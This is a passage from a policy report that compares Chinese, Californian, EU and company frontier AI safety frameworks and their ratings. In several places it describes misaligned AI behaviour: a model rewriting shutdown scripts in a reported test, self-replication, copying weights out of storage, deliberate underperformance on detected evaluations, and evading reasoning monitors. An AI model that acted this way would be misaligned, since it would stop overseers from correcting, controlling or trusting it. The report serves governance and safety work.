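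The framework separates the responsibilities of model developers, service providers and users, and gives guidelines for each stage from research to use. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants model developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. Regulators should match their measures to the grade of risk and try out new technology in "sandboxes", controlled settings that leave room for mistakes.

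Judging by the space each gets in the document, TC260 is putting more effort into agents than into model development. In the Chinese text, an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine pages and the guidelines for developing models about two. No heading in the table of contents is about capability thresholds or a developer's own safety policy. But TC260 promises to study "consensus" guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that it doesn't think the present framework settles that subject.

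### How guidance becomes a rule

Version 3.0 is less official than it sounds in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), which described it as issued by the Chinese government. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can use the framework as a ruler to measure companies against, although it isn't a mandatory law. A company could therefore have to answer questions about the framework without having broken any rule in it.

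The framework can become more binding in stages. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft "AI Safety Standards System", a plan of current and future standards for putting the framework into practice. The committee then drafts the individual documents. Some are practice guides, which TC260's secretariat classes as technical documents related to standards. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and ByteDance's Volcano Engine helped draft a January 2026 guide on the secure use of AI. Other documents become national standards, which are either recommended (code GB/T) or mandatory (code GB).

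A recommended standard can still become hard to avoid if a regulator bases its checks on it. The CAC's binding Interim Measures of August 2023 require providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. In April 2025 a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turned the goals of those measures into concrete criteria, with numerical thresholds for the evaluation. A provider that ignored the standard would have to persuade the regulator in some other way.

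The provisions on frontier risk have not yet become a filing requirement through this route. The standard covers 31 kinds of risk under headings such as content safety, discrimination, fair commerce, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed the Chinese rules for a conference in June 2026, found that the rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. A developer could probably register a chatbot without measuring how much it would help a novice make a pathogen.

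TC260 also published guidelines for responding to emergencies in generative AI services, as a draft in December 2024 and in final form in September 2025. They define four levels of severity and cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. They are also guidance, and much of their content concerns what a provider does after an incident has occurred.

The next step will most likely concern agents. TC260 had already made agent safety a priority for 2026, and version 3.0 now includes a long appendix that could be used to write a standard. Such a standard could limit what agents may access and do without requiring developers to decide in advance which models they would refuse to release.

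### A proposal to make company frameworks mandatory

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to close this gap by requiring frontier developers to evaluate their models for catastrophic risk and to maintain a frontier safety policy, their name for a frontier safety framework. The two duties complement each other, because a developer that only needed a policy could promise very little testing, and one that only needed to test would not have to decide what to do about a bad result.

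Their argument rests on emergency planning, which Chinese officials already apply to AI. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan put AI security on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. China's Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding.

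A frontier safety policy covers the first two phases. The developer prepares by announcing which dangerous capabilities it will test for, which results would trigger action and which safeguards it would then add. It monitors by running those tests at set intervals. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a building code, which prevents fires rather than just limiting the losses as a fire escape does.

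They also argue that regulators could build on existing work. GB/T 45654-2025 shows that the authorities are willing to set numerical pass marks for models. In November 2025, CAICT, the government-affiliated think tank behind the AIIA Commitments, reported on 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code. CAICT was therefore already interested in how much a model helps novices, the same criterion that Western frameworks use for weapons.

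The proposal is plausible given Chinese administrative practice, but the precedents support it less than they seem to. Counting banned answers to a fixed set of prompts is much easier than measuring how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so a regulator that uses pass marks for content may have no good equivalent for catastrophic risk. The emergency plan shows that officials take AI incidents seriously, but not that they want each company to write its own thresholds. They could just as well set the thresholds themselves, as they already do for content.

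Tying the new duty to registration would also be awkward. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public, and providers must comply before launch. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with the whole research and development process, and a company may use a powerful model internally for months before it has anything to register.

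## Do the three sets of texts ask for the same things?

A developer following any of the four main texts would look for risks in its models and try to reduce them. The texts differ on whether the developer must write its rules down, who can read them, and whether a bad test result stops a release.

The texts are also different kinds of document. Under SB 53 and the EU Code, each developer writes its own framework. The AIIA Commitments are a short list of promises and do not include a framework. The Shanghai framework is a ready-made one that a developer could adopt.

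### The four texts side by side

| | SB 53 | EU Code | AIIA Commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary template |
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | 22 signatories | Any developer that adopts it |
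| Risks covered | CBRN weapons; crimes and cyberattacks by unsupervised models; models that evade control | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the company identifies | Mainly reliability, data and infrastructure; the 2025 revision adds abuse "in frontier fields" | Cyber offense, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
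| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office | The developer, as undefined "risk baselines" | The framework words the lines; the developer decides whether its model has crossed them |
| Duty to refuse deployment | Only if the developer's own framework contains one | Yes, if the company judges the risk unacceptable | None | Yes, if deployment is suspended in the red zone |
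| Weight security | Describe how unreleased weights are protected | Set a security goal and meet it with listed controls or equivalents | No mention of weights | Stronger security from the yellow line upward |
| Outside evaluation | Describe how third parties are used | Required, with two exceptions | Expert red-teaming, not necessarily by outsiders | Its two publishers have tested other companies' models |
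| Internal use | Describe how the risk is managed; send regular summaries to a state office | The rule on proceeding also covers the company's own use | Risk management throughout development and deployment | Analysis starts before training; a red rating can halt development |
| Updating | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Yearly assessment; updates to the AI Office within five business days | General promise to keep improving | Second version after a year |
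| Who may read the document | Everyone, apart from redactions | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary only if necessary | No framework to read; companies disclose governance measures and model risks | Everyone can read the template |

Only California's document is both compulsory and public. The Code's framework is tied to a binding duty because the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. However, the framework's full text goes to a regulator. No law obliges a Chinese company to sign the AIIA Commitments or adopt the Shanghai framework.

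SB 53 is the only compulsory text, and it has no rule requiring developers to hold back a model whose risk is too high. It applies to every developer above its thresholds but lets each one decide whether to include such a rule in its framework. The Code and the Shanghai framework both contain this rule, but developers can decline to adopt either text. The AIIA Commitments are voluntary and have no such rule.

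The Shanghai framework gives a developer less freedom to set thresholds than the other three do, because it already specifies the red and yellow lines. Those lines are not binding, and a developer that adopts them still has to judge whether its own model has crossed one.

California asks for more than the EU in one respect, regular reporting on internal use. The Code's rule on proceeding covers a model's "use", which includes use by the company itself, according to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text. But the Code requires the detailed Model Report only when a model goes on the market. If a company used a powerful model in its own research for a year without releasing it, California's Office of Emergency Services could receive four summaries of the risks, while the AI Office might receive no Model Report.

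One document can meet both California's and the EU's requirements. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework that marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53, and which from neither, such as examples of good practice. A company that used it would have to include everything either text requires, so its published framework could be stricter than California law requires.

### Loss of control in all four texts

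Loss of control appears in some form in each text, which makes it a good test of how much the shared vocabulary means.

The Code defines loss of control most broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. It lists several ways this could happen, including self-replication, deception, resistance to goal changes, and a model creating or improving other AI models. SB 53 names loss of control in its opening findings, but its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing would meet the Code's definition, but it would fall under SB 53's definition only if the developer could foresee mass casualties or damage above the statute's minimum.

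The Shanghai framework at first split the subject into behaviors, such as deception and self-replication, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested separately. Version 2.0 treats it as a single area. The AIIA Commitments mentioned "uncontrollable elements" only as a research topic, and the 2025 revision dropped the phrase.

The texts differ even more in what a developer has to write. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds for loss of control and how it manages the risk from using its own models, including models that get around oversight. A few general paragraphs could meet this requirement. A signatory of the Code has to set out tiers, safeguards and forecasts specifically for this risk, and develop scenarios for how people could lose control.

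The Code also addresses a difficulty peculiar to this risk, that the model may be trying to pass the test. Its glossary counts detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming as deception, and the Model Report must explain how testers drew out the model's abilities. The company should tell the AI Office about changes such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. Security measures must also guard against the model itself, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it should not be able to copy its weights.

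A developer using the Shanghai framework would do the usual three-part analysis, treating the model itself as the threat source. An AIIA signatory writes nothing specifically about loss of control, apart from any research it shares under the original text.

DeepSeek V4 Pro failed a test by rewriting shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails. Suppose four developers, each working under only one of the texts, get this result shortly before a release.

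Under SB 53, the Californian developer must do whatever its own framework prescribes, whether that is a pause or only a review of the result by a senior manager. If the test was part of its catastrophic-risk assessment, the developer must summarize the result in its transparency report when it releases the model. It does not have to report the result as an incident, because the statute excludes deceptive behavior in a test designed to elicit it. An employee responsible for catastrophic risks could still go to the attorney general, and the statute bars the company from retaliating if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

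Under the Code, the signatory compares the result with its risk tiers and adds a safety margin, which should allow for the possibility that the model behaved better because it recognized the test. If the signatory judges the risk unacceptable, it may not release the model or use it internally until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. If it judges the risk acceptable, it must explain why to the AI Office. If the model later copied its own weights out of secure storage, the signatory would have to report that as a cybersecurity breach.

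Under the AIIA Commitments, the company should follow its internal procedures for reducing risk and tell the public about the model's limitations. It can release the model.

Under the Shanghai framework, a yellow rating would restrict the release and a red one could suspend it. It is unclear which rating a 40% failure rate would get, because Concordia AI did not assign one in its summary of the real result. Tse and colleagues left this risk out of the companion for open-weight models, so a developer that plans to publish its weights will find no separate rules for it there.

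Under two of the texts, the same test could therefore delay a release. Under the third, it could lead to whatever action the company had promised, and under the fourth, to a line in the documentation. Even the two stricter texts let the developer make the decisive judgment. A signatory of the Code that found a 40% rate acceptable could go ahead with the release, though it would have to defend that conclusion to officials.

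### Harmful manipulation

The texts divide differently on harmful manipulation. The EU's Code requires every signatory to assess this risk, which includes large-scale distortion of people's beliefs, and the Shanghai framework sets red lines for it. California's SB 53 leaves it out, and the Chinese industry's AIIA Commitments do not mention it. Under SB 53, a model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident, without human supervision, could count as a catastrophic risk because the statute covers theft by false pretense, but a model that helped a campaign deceive millions of voters would not. The omission can carry over into companies' own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI's framework covered CBRN, cyber and loss of control but not persuasion, and recommended that xAI add it or justify leaving it out. xAI has signed the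 Code's safety chapter, which makes the subject compulsory, although it may have given the AI Office a different document from the one reviewed.

### The CSIS comparison of nine frameworks

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the most systematic comparison so far. It covers nine texts up to June 2026: the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul Commitments, Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law, and six American state bills. Three of the bills had become law (SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315), two were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, and one, California's SB 1047, had been vetoed.

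CSIS found that all the texts it compared call for developers to write a safety framework, disclose it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Most also include security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The texts differ on outside evaluation, which Illinois made compulsory but which was removed from SB 53 and RAISE before they became law. The newer state bills also leave out SB 1047's full-shutdown requirement.

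The texts disagreed on four matters of scope.

| Subject | How the texts differ |
|---|---|
| Coverage | SB 53 and RAISE bind only developers; Illinois and Michigan add outside evaluators; SB 1047 would have added operators of computing clusters |
| Model size | The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations and can designate smaller models; SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ and adds a revenue test |
| Risk categories | The American bills share CBRN weapons and largely unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, and most add loss of control; the EU adds manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
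| Definition of catastrophe | The current American bills start at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage; the EU has no comparable minimum |

The EU's presumption would cover about six times as many models as California's threshold, based on May 2026 estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The estimates, which CSIS cites, put three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more between that and the EU's 10²⁵. CSIS infers that only OpenAI and xAI had models large enough for SB 53. There were probably more such companies, because companies rarely publish their training compute and the three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) all date from 2025.

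The EU rules may cover more companies than the Code's chairs intended. The chairs wrote in July 2025 that they had drafted the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or find other ways to single out the most advanced models. If the Commission did so, the EU and California rules would cover more similar groups of companies.

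CSIS compares the American definitions of catastrophe with the EU's "serious incident", which can be a single death. But companies must report a serious incident after it happens, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the framework has to cover in advance. The closer EU counterpart is systemic risk, which has no casualty figure but requires a significant impact on the EU market. The gap is still wide, but smaller than comparing one death with 50 suggests.

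CSIS probably overstates the agreement on transparency. It counts redacted and summarized versions as disclosure, so the Code meets its standard. But the clearest difference between the two texts is that SB 53 makes publication the central duty, while the Code requires even a public summary only under certain conditions.

### Adding a Chinese text

None of the nine texts is Chinese, although three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul Commitments. Adding the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) Commitments would reduce the number of measures the texts agree on from four to about two. AIIA signatories promise to assess and reduce risks, and to disclose their safety governance measures, which is a looser form of transparency. They do not promise to write a safety framework, although their promise to "clearly outline" their processes for identifying and mitigating risk could count as one under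 a generous definition. That definition would also include an internal procedures manual.

Even the two remaining measures would cover less than what CSIS means by them. Risk assessment in CSIS's nine texts covers dangerous capabilities, whereas the AIIA's version mostly covers ordinary reliability.

Adding the Shanghai framework instead would have nearly the opposite effect. It is itself a framework, covers risk assessment and mitigation, and has a rule for suspending a model, which current American state laws lack. Its risk areas are close to the Code's four specified risks. CSIS's summary, that governments agree on how to govern a model but disagree on what to govern, therefore doesn't extend neatly to China. The industry pledge weakens the agreement on how to govern, while the Shanghai framework is closer to Europe than California is on what to govern.

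The AIIA Commitments are also stronger evidence of what Chinese industry has promised than the Shanghai framework is. Companies signed the Commitments, whereas a laboratory and a safety organization wrote the framework for companies to use. A comparison that included only the Shanghai framework would greatly overstate how close Chinese industry's promises are to the Code.

CSIS attributes the similarities among the nine texts it compares to overlap in the people involved rather than to one government copying another. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group. Many of the same companies and civil-society organizations took part in both California and the EU.

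Some of these connections reach China. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed it as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's. Concordia AI is one of the organizations behind *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), along with Oxford, MIT and Stanford. The resemblance between the Shanghai framework and its Western counterparts is weak evidence that China and the West reached the same conclusions independently, because the writers had read the same policies and in some cases worked together.

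### Does agreement on process matter more than agreement on scope?

CSIS treats the four shared measures as a foundation for harmonizing laws across borders. That would make sense if the steps a developer goes through matter more than which models and risks those steps apply to.

The best argument for process is that scope is easier to change later. Once a company has testers, a way to set thresholds and someone with authority over releases, it can add a new risk by writing new tests. Legislators can likewise amend a number or add a category to an existing law, as has already happened in the United States. According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first of the state bills to add loss of control, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts then did the same. All three also adopted SB 53's lower figure of 50 deaths.

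Shared procedures also make it easier for regulators and companies to learn from one another. The European Commission reports that the Code's signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. If a signatory learned of a better test for deception through the taskforce, it could use it in its Californian framework with little extra work.

The argument for scope is that a process addresses only the risks included in it. Cyberattacks are one example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only vetted organizations access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. An obvious danger is that a criminal could direct such a model to carry out attacks. The Code's category of cyber offence includes that danger but SB 53's does not, so a developer could follow every procedure in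 the statute and still leave it out of its framework. Scope also determines which developers need a process at all. A developer whose largest model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under SB 53, however dangerous the model is.

Mythos can also support the opposing view. Anthropic restricted the model even though SB 53 did not require this, perhaps because a company that routinely tests for dangerous abilities will find some that the law omits. But CSIS points out that a different developer might have released the same model for commercial reasons.

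Each argument is right about different developers. For a large American company that sells in Europe, process probably matters more. It already has to cover the Code's wider list of risks if it has signed, and it can use the same tests and staff for California. For a developer below California's thresholds that doesn't operate in Europe, scope matters more, because neither regime gives it any duties, however closely the two agree. For most Chinese developers, the more basic problem is the lack of a published process, without which widening the list of risks would not help much. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code's measures with the policies of eight companies and listed a framework for all five American ones, but none for DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) or Alibaba Cloud.

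Developers may make different decisions even when the texts cover the same risk and set out the same steps. California and the EU both cover loss of control, and both have developers assess it and describe their safeguards. But they treat the failed shutdown test differently, because only the EU's Code bars developers from proceeding while they consider the risk unacceptable. CSIS lists this duty among the measures on which the states have not agreed.

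CSIS argues that only a binding rule can guarantee such restraint, since no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold Mythos. But on June 12, 2026, two months after the restricted release, the US government used an export-control directive to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The directive was based on trade law and national security policy, and it restricted access by citizenship, which none of the four texts does.

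## What have companies published, and how much does it commit them to?

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document for both California and the European Union. It is OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has had since 2023 and which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

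Anthropic also has two documents, whereas Google has kept one. The difference matters because SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking the framework it published under the law, but not necessarily for breaking a separate voluntary policy.

### One text for California and the EU

Most parts of OpenAI's joint document trace back to one regime or the other.

| Part of the document | Where it comes from |
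|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident | SB 53 |
| Four risk categories: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | EU Code |
| Loss of control as the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model | EU Code |
| Loss of control as evading a developer or user, or acting alone in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | SB 53 |
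| Safety margins, and written reasons for accepting a model's risk | EU Code |
| A decision every six months on whether to update the report on the most capable models | EU Code |
| Publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | SB 53 |

OpenAI's figure of 50 covers only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. This may make little difference, because the figure is an example within a broader definition of severe harm.

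OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. It made this promise to comply with the EU's Code, but SB 53 binds a developer to its own framework, so California's attorney general could arguably penalize OpenAI for breaking it.

A breach would be hard to prove. The published text sets three tiers each for cyber offense and CBRN but does not state which safeguards each tier requires or which combinations of tier and safeguards are acceptable. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Code requires safeguards for each tier, so the full version at the AI Office should be more specific.

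The biological tiers are fairly concrete. Tier 2 begins when a model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Tier 3 begins when a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process without human intervention. Because the Tier 2 baseline is fixed at 2021, OpenAI cannot place a model in a lower tier just because rival chatbots now give the same help.

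OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It promises less about outside experts, whom it "may" consult, and about internal use. Its framework covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

### The tiers for loss of control

OpenAI ranks models by how much they can do alone and how well they can hide it.

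| Tier | Ability | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex, multi-step tasks but falls short of expert humans | Shows "basic situational awareness when elicited" and deceives "in narrow, highly prompted scenarios" |
| 2 | "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks" | Can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its written reasoning |
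| 3 | "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", and able to work alone for long periods | Monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control" |

OpenAI calls all three tiers exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. None of the three descriptions mentions self-improvement, so it is hard to tell what the exception covers. It probably refers to the Preparedness Framework, which tracks self-improvement as a separate category.

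These tiers would also be awkward to apply to the shutdown test that DeepSeek V4 Pro failed, because they mostly measure whether a model could escape control, while the test measured whether it would try. A model can resist control by openly rewriting a shutdown script without being an expert or good at hiding.

OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for all four of its specified risks. This omission has since caused a dispute. OpenAI considers its work on this risk exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That view is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on what many users do over time.

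### Which companies keep one document

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the documents that the largest developers had published by June 3, 2026. The table combines that list with the companies' own texts.

| Company | Own policy | Separate compliance text | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025, updated March 2026) | Policy: chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research. Compliance text: cyber offense, CBRN, manipulation, sabotage and loss of control |
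| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Policy: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement. Compliance text: the Code's four risks |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | None | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025); Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | None listed | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological, loss of control |
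| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None listed | Malicious use, loss of control |

Anthropic was the first to separate legal compliance from voluntary safety policy. When it published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said this document would address SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that differed from the law. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps this division and leaves any differing legal requirements to separate documents.

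At both companies, the compliance text covers more risks than the operating policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its policy in February 2026. The compliance framework still covers all of them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack that killed 200 people would not meet this definition but would count under the joint document.

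The operating policies explain more about how the companies make decisions. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall risk from the company's public models, and from internal models that pose significant additional risks, and explains why the company chose to proceed. A named officer oversees compliance, and an outside party reviews the main procedures every year. Outsiders also review the report if it concerns a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it heavily, but the policy sets a very high bar for "highly capable".

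Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines policy and compliance in one text. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One tracked level is for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

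*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, judged the new version an improvement. It praised the earlier thresholds, the stronger protection against insiders, and the absence of a separate compliance text, but found the threshold for undermining human control vague and the governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph that mentions clear responsibilities and escalation procedures but does not name anyone who can block a release.

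Meta's two documents look more like successive policies than an operating policy and an accompanying legal document. Under its current approach, Meta considers only catastrophes that are plausible, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. xAI has analyzed in detail how its models could help with biological and chemical weapons, and identified five steps at which the models should not give substantial help. It did no similar analysis for other risks.

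The Future of Life Institute did not grade Microsoft or Amazon. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies lists one policy for each: Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which is unrelated to OpenAI's similarly titled document, and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. The comparison would not include any compliance text that either company has written since SB 53 took effect.

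### How firm are the promises?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all treat a model's ability to substantially help less skilled attackers as a reason for stronger safeguards. They leave themselves different ways to release such a model.

If a Google model could help poorly resourced attackers cause a severe biological disaster, Google would develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case. An internal body would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival had already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google could conclude that its own release would add little risk. The same test result could therefore lead to different decisions, depending on what competitors had released.

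Under the companion to the Shanghai framework, developers make a similar comparison. If every developer does this, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's biological tiers use a fixed 2021 baseline, which prevents this when the company assigns a model to a tier, but not necessarily when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google also treats its security levels as recommendations. It can accept weaker protection for model weights if that protection matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost, Google recommends very strong security but says the whole field must adopt it.

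Anthropic handles the same problem by separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. Protection against theft by the most capable states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promises to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

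Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions.

### A specimen for other companies

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the Code with SB 53 in a sample framework for developers to adapt. METR wrote it from the point of view of a hypothetical developer and left placeholders for the developer's own choices and reasons. METR released it into the public domain, so any company can copy it.

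METR does not consider the text state-of-the-art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, and warns that the text may not fully comply with either regime.

The specimen still shows that thresholds can be more precise than most companies make them. In the August 2025 version, one cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer would need strong protection against theft before it developed such a model, and identity checks on customers before it offered them the advanced cyber abilities. The November version has the developer run quick tests each time effective training compute doubles. An outsider could check whether a company had kept rules like these. OpenAI's second cyber tier, by comparison, depends on whether a model gives small organizations "substantial capability uplift".

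### What the ratings found

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a supporting quotation and a reason for every score.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the highest-scoring practice on each criterion would score 54%, which is the study's "peer ceiling".

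| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies can improve without a scientific breakthrough. A company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without knowing how to measure deception in a model. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

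Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A clear tolerance might be a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills more than 50 people. Companies instead used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Their measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research. They often wrote that they "may consider" important actions such as a pause, or would act "as appropriate".

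The percentages are low partly because SaferAI's researchers measured the companies against aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were or whether companies kept them, and some of the scoring was subjective. The study predates the documents of 2026. Its evidence on wording is probably more useful than its exact scores, because anyone can check the quotations.

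The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used a different method for its Summer 2026 index. It collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The grades for safety frameworks changed as follows from those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Public framework by June 3, 2026 |
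|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| xAI | D+ | D | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F | No |

The experts found that thresholds were rarely numerical and that hardly anyone had independent authority to enforce them. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises, in some cases by making them depend on competitors' behavior.

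Small changes in these grades mean little, because each expert decided how to weigh the indicators, the panel had a new member, and not every expert graded every area. xAI's grade fell although the framework listed for it had not changed since August 2025. Anthropic's grade rose in the period when the company dropped the pause. OpenAI's grade is based on the Preparedness Framework because the grading sheet does not list the joint document the company published six days before the deadline.

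The index also relies mostly on public information, which the Institute could not independently verify. The Institute's own panel did the grading, but the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so the index is not a fully separate check on SaferAI's findings. The two ratings agree on the main weaknesses, but they are based on many of the same passages.

### How many Chinese developers have a public framework?

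DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, the three Chinese companies in the latest count, had not published a frontier safety framework by June 3, 2026. The experts gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams. In 2025, Zhipu indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk. It later co-wrote the companion to the Shanghai framework, but that document is guidance for developers in general, not a policy for Zhipu's own releases.

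The count does not cover Moonshot AI, MiniMax or Tencent, although METR's December 2025 list had no Chinese developer either.

A company that has signed the Code may have given the AI Office a safety framework without publishing it. Mistral AI, a signatory, received an F partly because it had published no framework, but the experts would not have seen a detailed one submitted to the AI Office. The Chinese companies may also have unpublished internal rules, but they have not signed the Code.

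### Efficient compliance or a separate legal text?

Companies have good practical reasons to write two documents. The laws use compute thresholds and definitions of catastrophe that a company may not find useful for its own decisions. OpenAI gives this as a reason for keeping the Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the risks it considers most important.

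Companies can also set more ambitious goals when a policy is voluntary. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "ambitious but achievable", not as hard commitments. It would probably set easier goals if missing them could bring a penalty under SB 53.

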